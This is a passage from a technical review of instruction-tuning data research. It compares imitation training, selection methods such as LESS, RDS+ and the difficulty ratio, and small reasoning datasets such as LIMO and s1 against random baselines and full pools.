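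They then tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, programming with HumanEval, and knowledge and problem-solving with MMLU. More imitation data brought little or no improvement over the base model on any of these tests, and sometimes lowered the score. Larger base models did better on all three. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, which counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a reference answer.

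| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation widened the larger model's gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 16, while the factual examples narrowed it to 4. To make those examples, the researchers showed ChatGPT questions from the test's validation set and asked for similar ones.

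Exact matching may exaggerate both changes. A model that has learned to chat may answer "Who sang this song?" with a full sentence and be marked wrong even if the name is right, while a model trained on answers a few words long has learned the required format. So neither the drop from 20 to 15 nor the rise to 27 proves that the model's knowledge changed. This problem affects MMLU's multiple-choice questions less, and broad imitation didn't improve those scores either.

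As Gudibande and colleagues note, the study supports LIMA's claim that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge. It also shows that training on a lot of general conversation is a poor way to improve accuracy. But they did not compare curated examples with random ones, so the study isn't evidence that curation works. If anything, the 6,000 factual examples show the value of matching the training data to the test.

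### How preference can rise without accuracy

Gudibande and colleagues measured what the imitation models had learned by comparing the 13-billion-parameter model's responses with ChatGPT's.

| Measure | Base model | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
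| Correlation of length with ChatGPT's | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the model's answers resembled ChatGPT's nearly as closely as ChatGPT's answers resembled one another. When asked to compare two methods of reinforcement learning, both models wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A reader can quickly see that an answer is on topic and well organised, but has to know the subject to notice that its claims are false.

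Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly both before and after tuning, and a rater can check only 20 of its answers and judges the other 80 by presentation. If tuning raises the model's win rate on those 80 from 10 to 60 percent, its wins among them rise from 8 to 48, even though it answers no more questions correctly.

Model judges can make the same mistake even when the answer is a number. In Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics test, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA-trained model to one that was right three times as often. Diddee and Ippolito found a related problem when they compared AlpacaEval with IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions. Among models trained on small selected subsets, scores on the two tests had little correlation, and among those trained on larger subsets the correlation was almost negative.

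Preference still matters, because someone who wants a readable email benefits from a better-written one. Imitation also made the models less toxic. But preference can't replace accuracy as a measure of whether a small dataset taught a model to solve problems.

### Which claims rest on judges alone

The evidence for "less is more" varies considerably between claims. In this table, "graded" refers to examples selected by AlpaGasus's method.

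| Claim | Model judges | Human raters | Accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 graded examples beat all of Alpaca | Agree | Agree, 63 to 33 | Slightly better on three tests, worse on MMLU |
| 9,000 graded examples beat 9,000 random ones | Agree | No comparison | Slightly better on all four |
| 1,000 longest examples beat all of Alpaca | Agree | Agree, 71% win rate | Better on average |
| 1,000 longest examples beat 1,000 graded ones | Mostly agree | No comparison | Better in Shen's tests, about equal in Zhao and colleagues' |
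| 1,000 longest examples beat LIMA | Agree for 7B models, disagree for 13B | No comparison | LIMA better for Llama-2-7B |
| More Stack Exchange examples don't improve a LIMA-style model | Agree | No comparison | No comparison |

For the 71 percent, Zhao and colleagues collected 425 human preferences and told the raters to ignore length. They did not ask people to compare the longest examples with LIMA, so the claim that the longest examples beat LIMA rests on model judges alone. LIMA improved accuracy more, raising Llama-2-7B's average on four tests from 53.1 to 55.9 percent, while the longest examples added about one point. The group left out a fifth test, HellaSwag, because its questions include some of the wikiHow articles in LIMA.

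In 2025, Moon and colleagues further weakened the claim that the longest examples beat LIMA, since either set could win under suitable training settings.

LIMA's finding that scores stayed flat as training data increased also depends entirely on a model judge. O'Neill and colleagues' 2026 experiments showed that a judge's scores for one task can hold steady while the model being judged gets worse at following other instructions.

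## Selecting from millions of examples: when methods beat a random draw

Alpaca's 52,000 examples are a small pool by the standards of general assistants. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count 326,153 examples in the training set of Tülu 2 and 939,344 in that of Tülu 3, two openly documented model families from the Allen Institute for AI. The chat version of the institute's Olmo 3, released in 2025, used more than two million prompts. The institute's training sets grew in the same years that other researchers reported success with a few thousand examples.

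The developers also had far more data than they used. The original sources of Tülu 2 contain 5.8 million distinct examples, and those of Tülu 3 contain 4.8 million. Nobody can read that many, so researchers have proposed algorithms that score every example and keep the best. A random draw takes almost no compute, so a scoring method is worth using only if its results are better by enough to justify the extra compute. Most methods that avoid an outside grader select examples using the model's loss, its gradients or its internal representation of the text.

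### Loss: the difficulty ratio

*From Quantity to Quality* (2023) proposed a score called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD. It divides the model's average loss per token on an answer $y$ when the question $x$ comes first by its average loss on the same answer alone:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}.$$

Suppose that after a question about the capital of France, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the end marker 0.8. The average loss is 0.916 / 2 = 0.458. Without the question, the probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.3, for an average loss of 4.056. The ratio of the two losses is 0.458 / 4.056 ≈ 0.11. For a short story, the loss might be 1.8 with the prompt and 2.0 without it, a ratio of 0.9. The method keeps examples with high ratios, on the theory that a model learns most from examples where the instruction does little to make the answer predictable.

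The developer first trains the model briefly on about 1,000 varied examples, then uses it to score the whole pool. ChatGPT rated samples from the two ends of Alpaca's ranking and judged the high-ratio instructions to be broader, more complex and more dependent on knowledge, but less clear. A high ratio can therefore mean that a task is hard or just that it is vague.

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) calculate the ratio from perplexities ($e^{\text{loss}}$) instead of losses, which can reverse a ranking. An example with losses of 0.5 and 1.0 has a loss ratio of 0.5, and one with losses of 1.8 and 3.0 has a ratio of 0.6, so the second looks harder. The two examples' perplexity ratios are $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ and $e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$, so the second looks easier.

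### Gradients: LESS

The difficulty ratio does not depend on what the developer wants the model to do. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses a few sample questions and answers for a target task, and estimates how much each training example would lower the loss on those samples.

The gradient of an example contains one number for each parameter, which measures how fast the loss on that example rises as the parameter rises. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If $z$ is a training example, $z'$ a target example and $\eta$ the learning rate, one simple update on $z$ changes the loss on $z'$ by approximately

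$$-\eta \, \langle \nabla \ell(z'), \nabla \ell(z) \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Take a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a target gradient of (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) gives 2 + 1 = 3 and lowers the target loss by about 0.03. One with gradient (−1, 1) gives −2 + 1 = −1 and raises it by about 0.01.

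Real gradients have billions of entries and change as the model learns. LESS therefore trains a LoRA adapter on a random 5 percent of the pool for four epochs, saves a copy after each epoch, and calculates gradients only for the adapter. A random projection compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. For training examples, LESS replaces the raw gradient with the update that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would make. It also uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product, which would favour short answers because long answers average over many tokens and tend to have smaller gradients. LESS scores each example for every subtask and keeps the highest score.

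Xia, Malladi and colleagues selected from a pool of about 270,000 examples, using 9 to 285 target examples per test. They report that the top 5 percent chosen by their method, LESS, often trained a better model than the full pool. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, later used a pool from the same sources and found a smaller benefit. Llama-2-7B scored 50.2 on MMLU when trained on the 5 percent chosen by LESS, 46.5 on a random 5 percent and 51.6 on the full pool. At 0.5 percent, or about 1,350 examples, it scored 45.2 with LESS and 45.0 with a random draw.

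They blame redundancy. LESS scores each example separately, so a very small selection may consist largely of near-copies that all push the model in the same direction. Their method penalizes examples similar to those already chosen and adds as many as ten synthetic examples. It scored 47.9 with 0.5 percent of the pool, and beat LESS and random selection in all nine combinations of model and test. But BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, also beat LESS on two of the three tests at that size, without using gradients.

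### Representations: RDS+ and round-robin picking

RDS+, the method Ivison and colleagues favour, also needs sample queries, but it runs each text through the model only once. At every token, the model's last layer produces a vector called a hidden state. RDS+ averages these vectors with weights proportional to position, so a text of three tokens has weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so only the later states can reflect most of the text. RDS+ then uses cosine similarity to measure how close each candidate is to each query.

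The queries take turns to pick. Suppose one query is a mathematics problem and the other a programming task, and the pool has four candidates:

| Query | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Programming | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The method first selects A for the mathematics query and removes it from the pool. A also scores highest for the programming query, but it is no longer available, so the method selects C. If there is room for a third example, it selects B for the mathematics query. Ranking candidates by their best score for any query, as LESS originally did, would have selected A and B first, with neither chosen for the programming task. Nayak and colleagues tested that rule with LESS's gradients, and it did consistently badly on three of five tests.

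Ivison and colleagues built one dataset for several tests in the same way, selecting examples for each test in turn. This gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 47.9 when they selected examples by their average similarity across the tests. Similarities are higher for mathematics than for chat, so averaging tends to fill the dataset with examples that suit mathematics.

### Six methods against five random draws

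Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested whether such methods still work on pools closer to those developers use. The group came from Jilin University and Alibaba, whose Qwen2 models were tuned on more than 500,000 examples. One pool was OpenHermes2.5, with over a million mostly machine-written examples from 16 sources. The other was about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of real users' chats with ChatGPT.

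Each method picked 10,000 examples. Besides LESS and the difficulty ratio, the group tried SelectIT, which relies on the grades the model itself gives examples under differently worded prompts, and a rule that takes the examples with the highest loss. Two other methods, DiverseEvol and ZIP, aim for diversity. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples unlike those it already has, and ZIP picks text that compresses poorly, since repetitive text compresses well. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The averages for random selection are calculated from the five draws.

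| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |
| Random, average of five | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.04–59.26 | 51.64–54.01 | 58.52–59.55 | 52.79–54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| Difficulty ratio | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
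| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Highest loss | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |

Five of the methods' 24 results beat the best of the five random draws, and ten fell below the worst. If each method were equivalent to a sixth random draw, about four results would beat the best draw by luck and about four would fall below the worst. As a group, the methods therefore did worse than random selection.

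Xia, Yu and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. That adds little, because their test appears to combine scores from benchmarks where typical scores range from about 35 to 80 percent, and such a spread would hide a gain of one or two points. The comparison was also unfair to LESS, which is meant to match a target task but was given 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target.

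The study's other conclusion is that diversity matters more than quality scores. To test this, the group sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and took the best-scoring ones from each cluster. Six of eight results improved, including a rise from 47.59 to 52.52 for the highest-loss rule with Llama3-8B, but all eight remained below the random average. Clustering thus recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost by selecting on scores. Picking the longest examples within each cluster raised Llama3-8B two to three points above the random average but did not help Qwen2-7B.

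Diddee and Ippolito found similar instability on four smaller pools. When they selected from Dolly and tested on AlpacaEval, the difficulty ratio was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples but the worst for choosing 10,000. Only DEITA beat random selection on AlpacaEval in every setting. It combines a trained grader with a check that each new example differs from those already chosen.

They also drew random sets after removing every example that any method had ranked in its top 10,000. These sets did worse than the methods' selections in most comparisons. The methods evidently do find useful examples, but an ordinary random draw usually includes enough of them too.

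### From 200,000 to 5.8 million examples

Ivison and colleagues found a method that did beat random selection, and its lead was larger when the pool was larger. They combined the original sources of Tülu 2 in full, which gave them 5.8 million examples, 94 percent of them from Open Orca and FLAN. For each of seven tests, they selected 10,000 examples, trained Llama 2 7B on them for two epochs and measured its score on that test. They did this with both the full pool and a sample of 200,000 examples.

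| Method | Average, 200,000 in pool | Average, 5.8 million in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Difficulty ratio | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Embedding model NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embedding model GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Balanced random selection takes equal numbers of examples from each source until a source runs out. The score for simple random selection barely changed, as expected, because a random draw from a bigger pool of the same kind gives similar examples. Rules that select the examples with the most extreme scores probably did worse because a bigger pool contains more odd examples. A method that looks for close matches to a query can find closer ones in a bigger pool.

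About 85 percent of the improvement in RDS+ came from two tests. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 20.9 to 33.9, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 42.3 to 53.5. Nearly four-fifths of its lead over LESS on the smaller pool came from one programming test with only 148 problems, and LESS did better on mathematics and on TydiQA, which tests reading in several languages. The RDS+ scores come from single runs, while the random scores are averages of three.

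In this experiment, RDS+ selected a different training set for each test. A general assistant needs a single set, so the researchers next selected 326,000 examples for all seven tests together. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the mixture Tülu 2's developers put together. GSM8K again accounted for more than half of the lead over random selection. On MMLU, RDS+ scored 1.3 points below random selection.

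RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size the group tried. With 326,000 examples, or 6 percent of the pool, it came within 0.1 points of training on the full pool. With more than a million, it did better than the full pool, so some of the remaining examples apparently lowered scores on these tests.

### The cost of choosing

Scoring a pool takes computation that could go into training on more examples. Let $P$ be the number of examples in the pool and $D$ the number selected. After removing the factors common to all methods, the cost estimates of Ivison and colleagues for selection plus two epochs of training are

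$$C_{\text{random}} = 6D, \qquad C_{\text{RDS+}} = 2P + 6D, \qquad C_{\text{LESS}} = 9P + 6D.$$

Training on the whole pool takes $6P$ of compute, and by these estimates, scoring it with LESS takes one and a half times as much. LESS is therefore worth using only if the developer will reuse the stored gradients for other tasks or can calculate them with a smaller model. The researchers did not run LESS on the full 5.8 million examples because doing so was beyond their budget.

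For RDS+, the balance depends on how many examples the developer keeps:

| Examples selected from 5.8 million | Random (millions of units) | RDS+ (millions of units) | RDS+ relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 11.66 | 194 times |
| 326,000 | 1.96 | 13.56 | 6.9 times |
| 2,500,000 | 15.00 | 26.60 | 1.8 times |

Selecting 326,000 examples and training on them takes about 39 percent as much computation as training on the full pool, and gives nearly the same average score. But the same computation would be enough to train on about 2.3 million random examples. Ivison and colleagues found that, for equal total computation, RDS+ beat random selection only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. The formula counts two passes over the pool for RDS+, though one seems sufficient, so the true threshold may be lower.

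For small selections, choosing the data also takes much more processor time than training on it. Training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour on one Nvidia H100, while computing the representations for the Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours. A smaller model can compute the representations. Models trained on data selected with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 for data selected with Llama 2 7B. Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 brought no improvement, with an average of 62.4.

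Most selection papers use smaller pools, where the cost of scoring examples can cancel out the saving from training on fewer of them. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring Alpaca by difficulty ratio costs $111.15, about seven times as much as training on the whole dataset.

### Selection without samples from the tests

RDS+ has an advantage over a random draw because its queries come from the same sources as the test questions. They include eight worked GSM8K problems and 500 questions from SQuAD, a test of reading Wikipedia passages. Using these queries is not contamination, since they are not the test questions, but it does steer selection toward examples that resemble the tests. RDS+ selected more examples with written-out reasoning for GSM8K and more code for the programming test. A search for close matches would also tend to find any leaked test questions in the pool. Ivison and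 colleagues describe removing exact duplicates, but not searching for leaks.

They also tested RDS+ with queries from Arena Hard, which contains difficult requests people had put to chatbots, and WildChat, which contains more ordinary ones. The columns below use different base models, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Training data | Tülu 2 pool, 326,000 selected | Tülu 3 pool, 939,000 selected |
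|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Developers' own mixture | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+, queries matched to the tests | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, Arena Hard queries | 50.4 | 67.3 |
| RDS+, WildChat queries | 47.8 | not reported |

The researchers infer from the first pool that good queries produce a mixture that works on unseen tasks. Results from the second pool contradict this. Compared with balanced random selection, using Arena Hard queries lowered the SQuAD score from 87.4 to 66.3 and the TydiQA score from 68.8 to 49.4, but raised the AlpacaEval score from 72.4 to 84.5. The queries were chat requests, and the resulting model was better at chat but much worse at reading. RDS+ therefore beats random selection reliably only when the developer can say in advance what the model is for and supply examples.

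The developers' own mixture for Tülu 3 also scored below a random draw of the same size. This doesn't show that their curation failed, because about 12 percent of their mixture trains the model to refuse or safely handle certain requests, which none of the seven tests measures. The random draw also had an advantage on GSM8K, since more than half of the unfiltered pool is mathematics from one source.

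### A different winner on each test

Seven selections lead or tie for the lead on at least one test in the 326,000-example comparison. The rule that picks examples with middling loss comes first on MMLU, and NV-Embed comes first on SQuAD. Balanced random selection and the Tülu 2 mixture tie for first on BBH. Each of the other four tests has one of the three versions of RDS+ in first place.

The difficulty ratio's results show how much a single benchmark can mislead. It had the lowest average of any method, 35.7, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 57.4, well above the 45.6 of standard RDS+. On SQuAD it scored 17.0, while balanced random selection scored 87.9. The difficulty ratio had favoured users' conversations with ChatGPT, which train a model to write the full answers that AlpacaEval's judge rates highly. The scoring for SQuAD and Natural Questions penalises correct but wordy responses.

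Diddee and Ippolito saw the same reversal with random selection, which did worst on MMLU but was competitive on a wider set of tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell a faithful response from an unfaithful one, training on the full dataset beat every selected or random subset. Researchers who choose their benchmark after seeing such results could support almost any position on data selection.

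### Results from 2026

Later experiments have not identified a single best method. Nayak and colleagues separated how to represent examples from how to pick from the resulting scores, two choices that earlier papers had combined. When they picked round-robin from a Tülu 2 pool, LESS's gradients did best on three of five tests and RDS+ did best on mathematics. When the pool was the Olmo 3 tuning data, RDS+ and an ordinary embedding model matched or beat LESS. Random draws usually trailed at 500 examples but often caught up as the selection grew towards 10,000.

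They also trained models on groups of 500 examples at different distances from the queries. Only LESS's distances consistently predicted the loss on the queries. Yet when they trained on just the closest group, the embedding model's choices scored higher than LESS's on four of the five tests, despite a much higher loss. LESS is designed to reduce the loss, so this result weakens the case for computing gradients when the goal is accuracy.

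Necula and colleagues had found that the ratio of response length to prompt length best predicted held-out loss, and they checked whether another measure accounted for this. In FLAN, examples whose responses were moderately similar in meaning to their prompts had trained better models than the most similar examples. The moderately similar group also contained 49 percent of the examples with the highest length ratios, and it lost its advantage when the researchers removed those examples. Removing the most similar examples, however, hardly affected the results for the length ratio.

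Selecting by length ratio may help simply because it avoids very short answers. In the top third of FLAN by this ratio, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5. In the rest, the medians were 113.5 and 3, so many of those examples train the model to produce little more than a label. The study had no random baseline, and the rule may help much less on a pool with few one-word answers.

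Han and Huang score an example by how much it helps the model as a demonstration in the prompt. For each candidate, they find related but varied and difficult questions, and measure how much the demonstration lowers those questions' difficulty ratios. If a ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the influence is 0.2. They give more weight to influence on less similar questions, and exclude near-duplicates in a final check.

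Training on the 10 percent of examples this method selected from Alpaca-GPT4, or from a similar dataset called WizardLM, beat training on the full dataset in a model judge's comparisons. The method also beat the simpler difficulty ratio in three of four settings. The main experiments had no random baseline, so they can't show whether the scoring or the smaller size was responsible. In a medical experiment that did include one, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.0 percent on the MedQA exam after training on the selected 30 percent of a medical dataset, compared with 29.5 percent after training on a random 30 percent and 44.2 percent after training on all of it. Mistral-7B scored only 2.5 points higher on the same exam with the selected set than with the random one. Han and Huang report a single score for each random set, so it is hard to know how much of Llama's larger gap came from an unlucky draw.

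The paper's abstract says that difficulty correlates negatively with influence, but the paper reports positive rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.26. At the top of the rankings, the two are almost unrelated. The hardest tenth and the most influential tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 shared 10.1 percent of their examples, about what would be expected by chance.

Careful filtering can also leave a model slightly worse. *IKS-Instruct* (Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for teaching traditional Indian knowledge in seven languages. The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on successive versions, and five model judges rated the responses out of 10. The model trained on 13,882 examples scored 6.39, and the one trained on about 20,000 scored 6.33. The researchers then removed many error-prone examples, including 71 percent of those on Vedic mathematics, and added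 1,693 new ones that passed their checks. The resulting set of 7,130 was cleaner by several measures, but the model trained on it scored 6.12.

The result is a reason not to assume that cleaner data make a better model, but it does not isolate the effect of curation. About 61 percent of the 13,882-example version was in Tamil, a much larger share than in the full dataset, and the curated set was not a subset of it. There was also no random set of 7,130 examples for comparison, and model judges may miss the arithmetic errors that the filtering was meant to remove. Nemotron-Nano, a general-purpose model that had not trained on any version of the dataset, scored highest, at 6.54.

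## LIMO, s1 and OpenThoughts: hundreds or a million examples for reasoning

Responses in Open-Platypus average about 225 tokens, enough for a short worked answer. By early 2025, developers were training models on solutions thousands of tokens long to improve their scores in mathematics and science. Two groups reported that about a thousand of these solutions could produce a strong reasoning model. A third group ran more than a thousand experiments on the same kind of data and built a dataset of 1.2 million examples. All three worked mainly with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and their results conflict less than the difference in dataset size suggests.

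### Copying a teacher's working

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Other developers can get much of the benefit more cheaply through distillation. They give questions to a teacher model such as R1, record its working and answers, and train a student model on them with the usual next-token loss.

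The working reads like a rough draft, with doubts that a textbook would leave out. In a response shown in *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the model expresses doubt about whether 24 minutes is 0.4 hours, calculates 24/60, and continues.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested how much these drafts matter. They trained one model on 12,000 solutions averaging 11,593 tokens and another on the same solutions with the self-checking removed, which averaged 328 tokens. The score fell from 84.0 to 61.8 percent on MATH-500, and from 34.0 to 5.0 percent on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students. The shortened set also contained far less text, so the experiment can't separate the value of checking from the value of length.

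A dataset with few examples can also contain many tokens if its solutions are long. A thousand solutions of 11,600 tokens each contain 11.6 million tokens, about 15 times as many as LIMA's thousand examples.

### LIMO: 817 problems from tens of millions

In February 2025, Ye and colleagues published a test of whether LIMA's "less is more" applied to hard mathematics. They started with tens of millions of problems, including past AIME papers and the MATH collection. First they dropped every problem that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. Then they ran stronger models, including R1, several times on the rest and kept only the problems that these models often failed. Finally, they sampled across subjects and difficulty levels, which reduced the set to 817 problems.

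The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong final answers and read the rest together to work out what made the best ones good. They settled on clear organisation with more detail at the hard steps, gradual explanation, and very frequent checking. They then used rules and a language model to choose the final solutions by these criteria.

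Ye and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters. They call it a base model, but Alibaba had already tuned it to follow instructions. For comparison, they also trained the same model on two much larger sets: 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, whose solutions show ordinary step-by-step working, and OpenThoughts-114k, whose solutions R1 wrote. The table gives accuracy in percent. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions.

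| Test | Before training | NuminaMath, 100,000 | OpenThoughts, 114,000 | LIMO, 817 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 6.5 | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 59.2 | 80.6 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 25.8 | 42.9 | 66.7 |
| Elementary mathematics in Chinese | 56.7 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 76.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 49.9 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 72.8 |

The paper's text gives LIMO's average as 72.1, but the ten scores in its table average 72.8. The 40.5-point improvement across the ten tests reported in the abstract is LIMO's lead over the NuminaMath model, which scored much worse after training than before. LIMO's gain over the starting model was 22.9 points, which is still large for 817 examples. The gain extended to science questions and problems in Chinese, although the training set had neither.

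LIMO's advantage over OpenThoughts-114k is less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap of 6.9 points amounts to about two of them. More seriously, Guha and colleagues, who developed OpenThoughts, report that their 32-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts-114k averaged 83.7 on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a third competition. Ye and colleagues got an average of only 70.4 from the same dataset on the same three tests, where LIMO averaged 81.3. If the developers' figure is right, 114,000 examples did slightly better than 817.

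Part of that discrepancy may come from scoring. Guha and colleagues used two different programs to extract the final answers from one model's responses to MATH-500, and got scores of 55.0 and 82.2 percent. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that such a score describes a whole system, including the prompt, decoding settings and stopping rule, and that studies that omit these details are hard to compare. Reported scores for the starting model also differ. Ye and colleagues measured 16.5 percent on AIME 2024 by averaging 16 attempts at each problem, while the s1 paper reports 26.7 percent for the same model from a single attempt with no randomness.

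### s1: a thousand examples with a random baseline

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with a smaller pool than LIMO but ran the comparison that LIMO lacked. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write the reasoning and answers. After removing questions with technical errors or bad formatting, they discarded any that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could solve, but exempted 384 questions from sources they trusted. They filled the remaining places by repeatedly picking a subject at random and drawing one question from it, favouring questions with long solutions.

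The resulting set, s1K, has 1,000 examples in 50 subjects. The researchers' grader judged only 53.6 percent of its answers correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues later found that wrong solutions can train a model about as well as right ones, which suggests that keeping them did little harm.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K and on several alternatives from the same pool.

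| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1K | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Spread evenly over subjects | 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

These figures are fairly good evidence that a thousand examples worked nearly as well as 59,000 on these tests, with this model and teacher. The model trained on the whole pool solved one more AIME problem and one fewer MATH-500 problem than the model trained on s1K, and its training took 394 processor-hours instead of 7.

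It is less certain that the choice of examples mattered. s1K beat the random draw by 13.3 points on AIME, which is four problems. Even if the model trained on s1K solved everything the other model solved and four more, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. s1K's leads on the other two tests were smaller, and the researchers' 95 percent intervals for them include zero. The evidence against choosing by subject alone is stronger, because training on that set did not change the AIME score, which stayed seven problems below s1K's. Picking the longest solutions gave the best science score, 59.6 percent, but did worse than s1K on the two mathematics tests.

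Some of s1's fame comes from budget forcing, a technique unrelated to the training data that lets the developer control how long the model works on a problem. A program can stop the model early by inserting the marker that ends its working, or keep it going by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two letters "r" in "raspberry" and is about to finish. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, a gain of two problems. The paper claims that s1 exceeds OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27 percent, which is the relative difference between the higher score and o1-preview's 44.6 percent.

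Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had been exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that the thousand examples merely activated what it had learned, a view they liken to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim more firmly, saying the result reveals reasoning ability "latent in pretrained weights". The s1 experiments can't test this claim because they used only one starting model, but the LIMO experiments did test it.

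### Solutions, problems and the starting model

Ye and colleagues ran three experiments, each varying one factor. In the first, they gathered solutions to 500 LIMO problems and sorted them into five levels of quality. The model trained on the best solutions beat the one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH-500.

"Quality" here partly measures length, because the researchers gave high marks for full explanation and repeated checking. Models trained on the lowest level wrote responses averaging 230 tokens, and those trained on the highest, the fifth, averaged 5,290. Length doesn't fully explain the models' scores, though, because those trained on the third and fourth levels wrote nearly as much as those trained on the fifth and still scored lower.

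In the second experiment, R1 wrote all the solutions and only the problems changed. One set had 500 easy problems from MATH, another had 500 harder ones from MATH, and the third had 500 from past AIME papers. The model trained on the AIME set scored 51.5 percent on AIME 2024, 16 points higher than the model trained on the easy set. The AIME problems were harder, but they also came from the same competition as the test, so familiarity with its style may have helped. That model also did best on MATH-500, with 91.2 percent, which suggests that difficulty had some effect of its own.

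If the 16 points are the gap between the easy set and the AIME set, the model trained on the easy set scored about 35 percent, roughly 19 points above the starting model. In that case, more than half of the improvement came from R1's solutions to 500 problems not chosen for difficulty.

In the third experiment, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older Alibaba model with the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 60.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 percent for Qwen2.5.

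Ye and colleagues had proposed that a few well-constructed demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning if a model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining. This result supports that hypothesis, because both models trained on identical solutions and the 47-point difference must therefore come from something in the newer model. The researchers point to its better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code.

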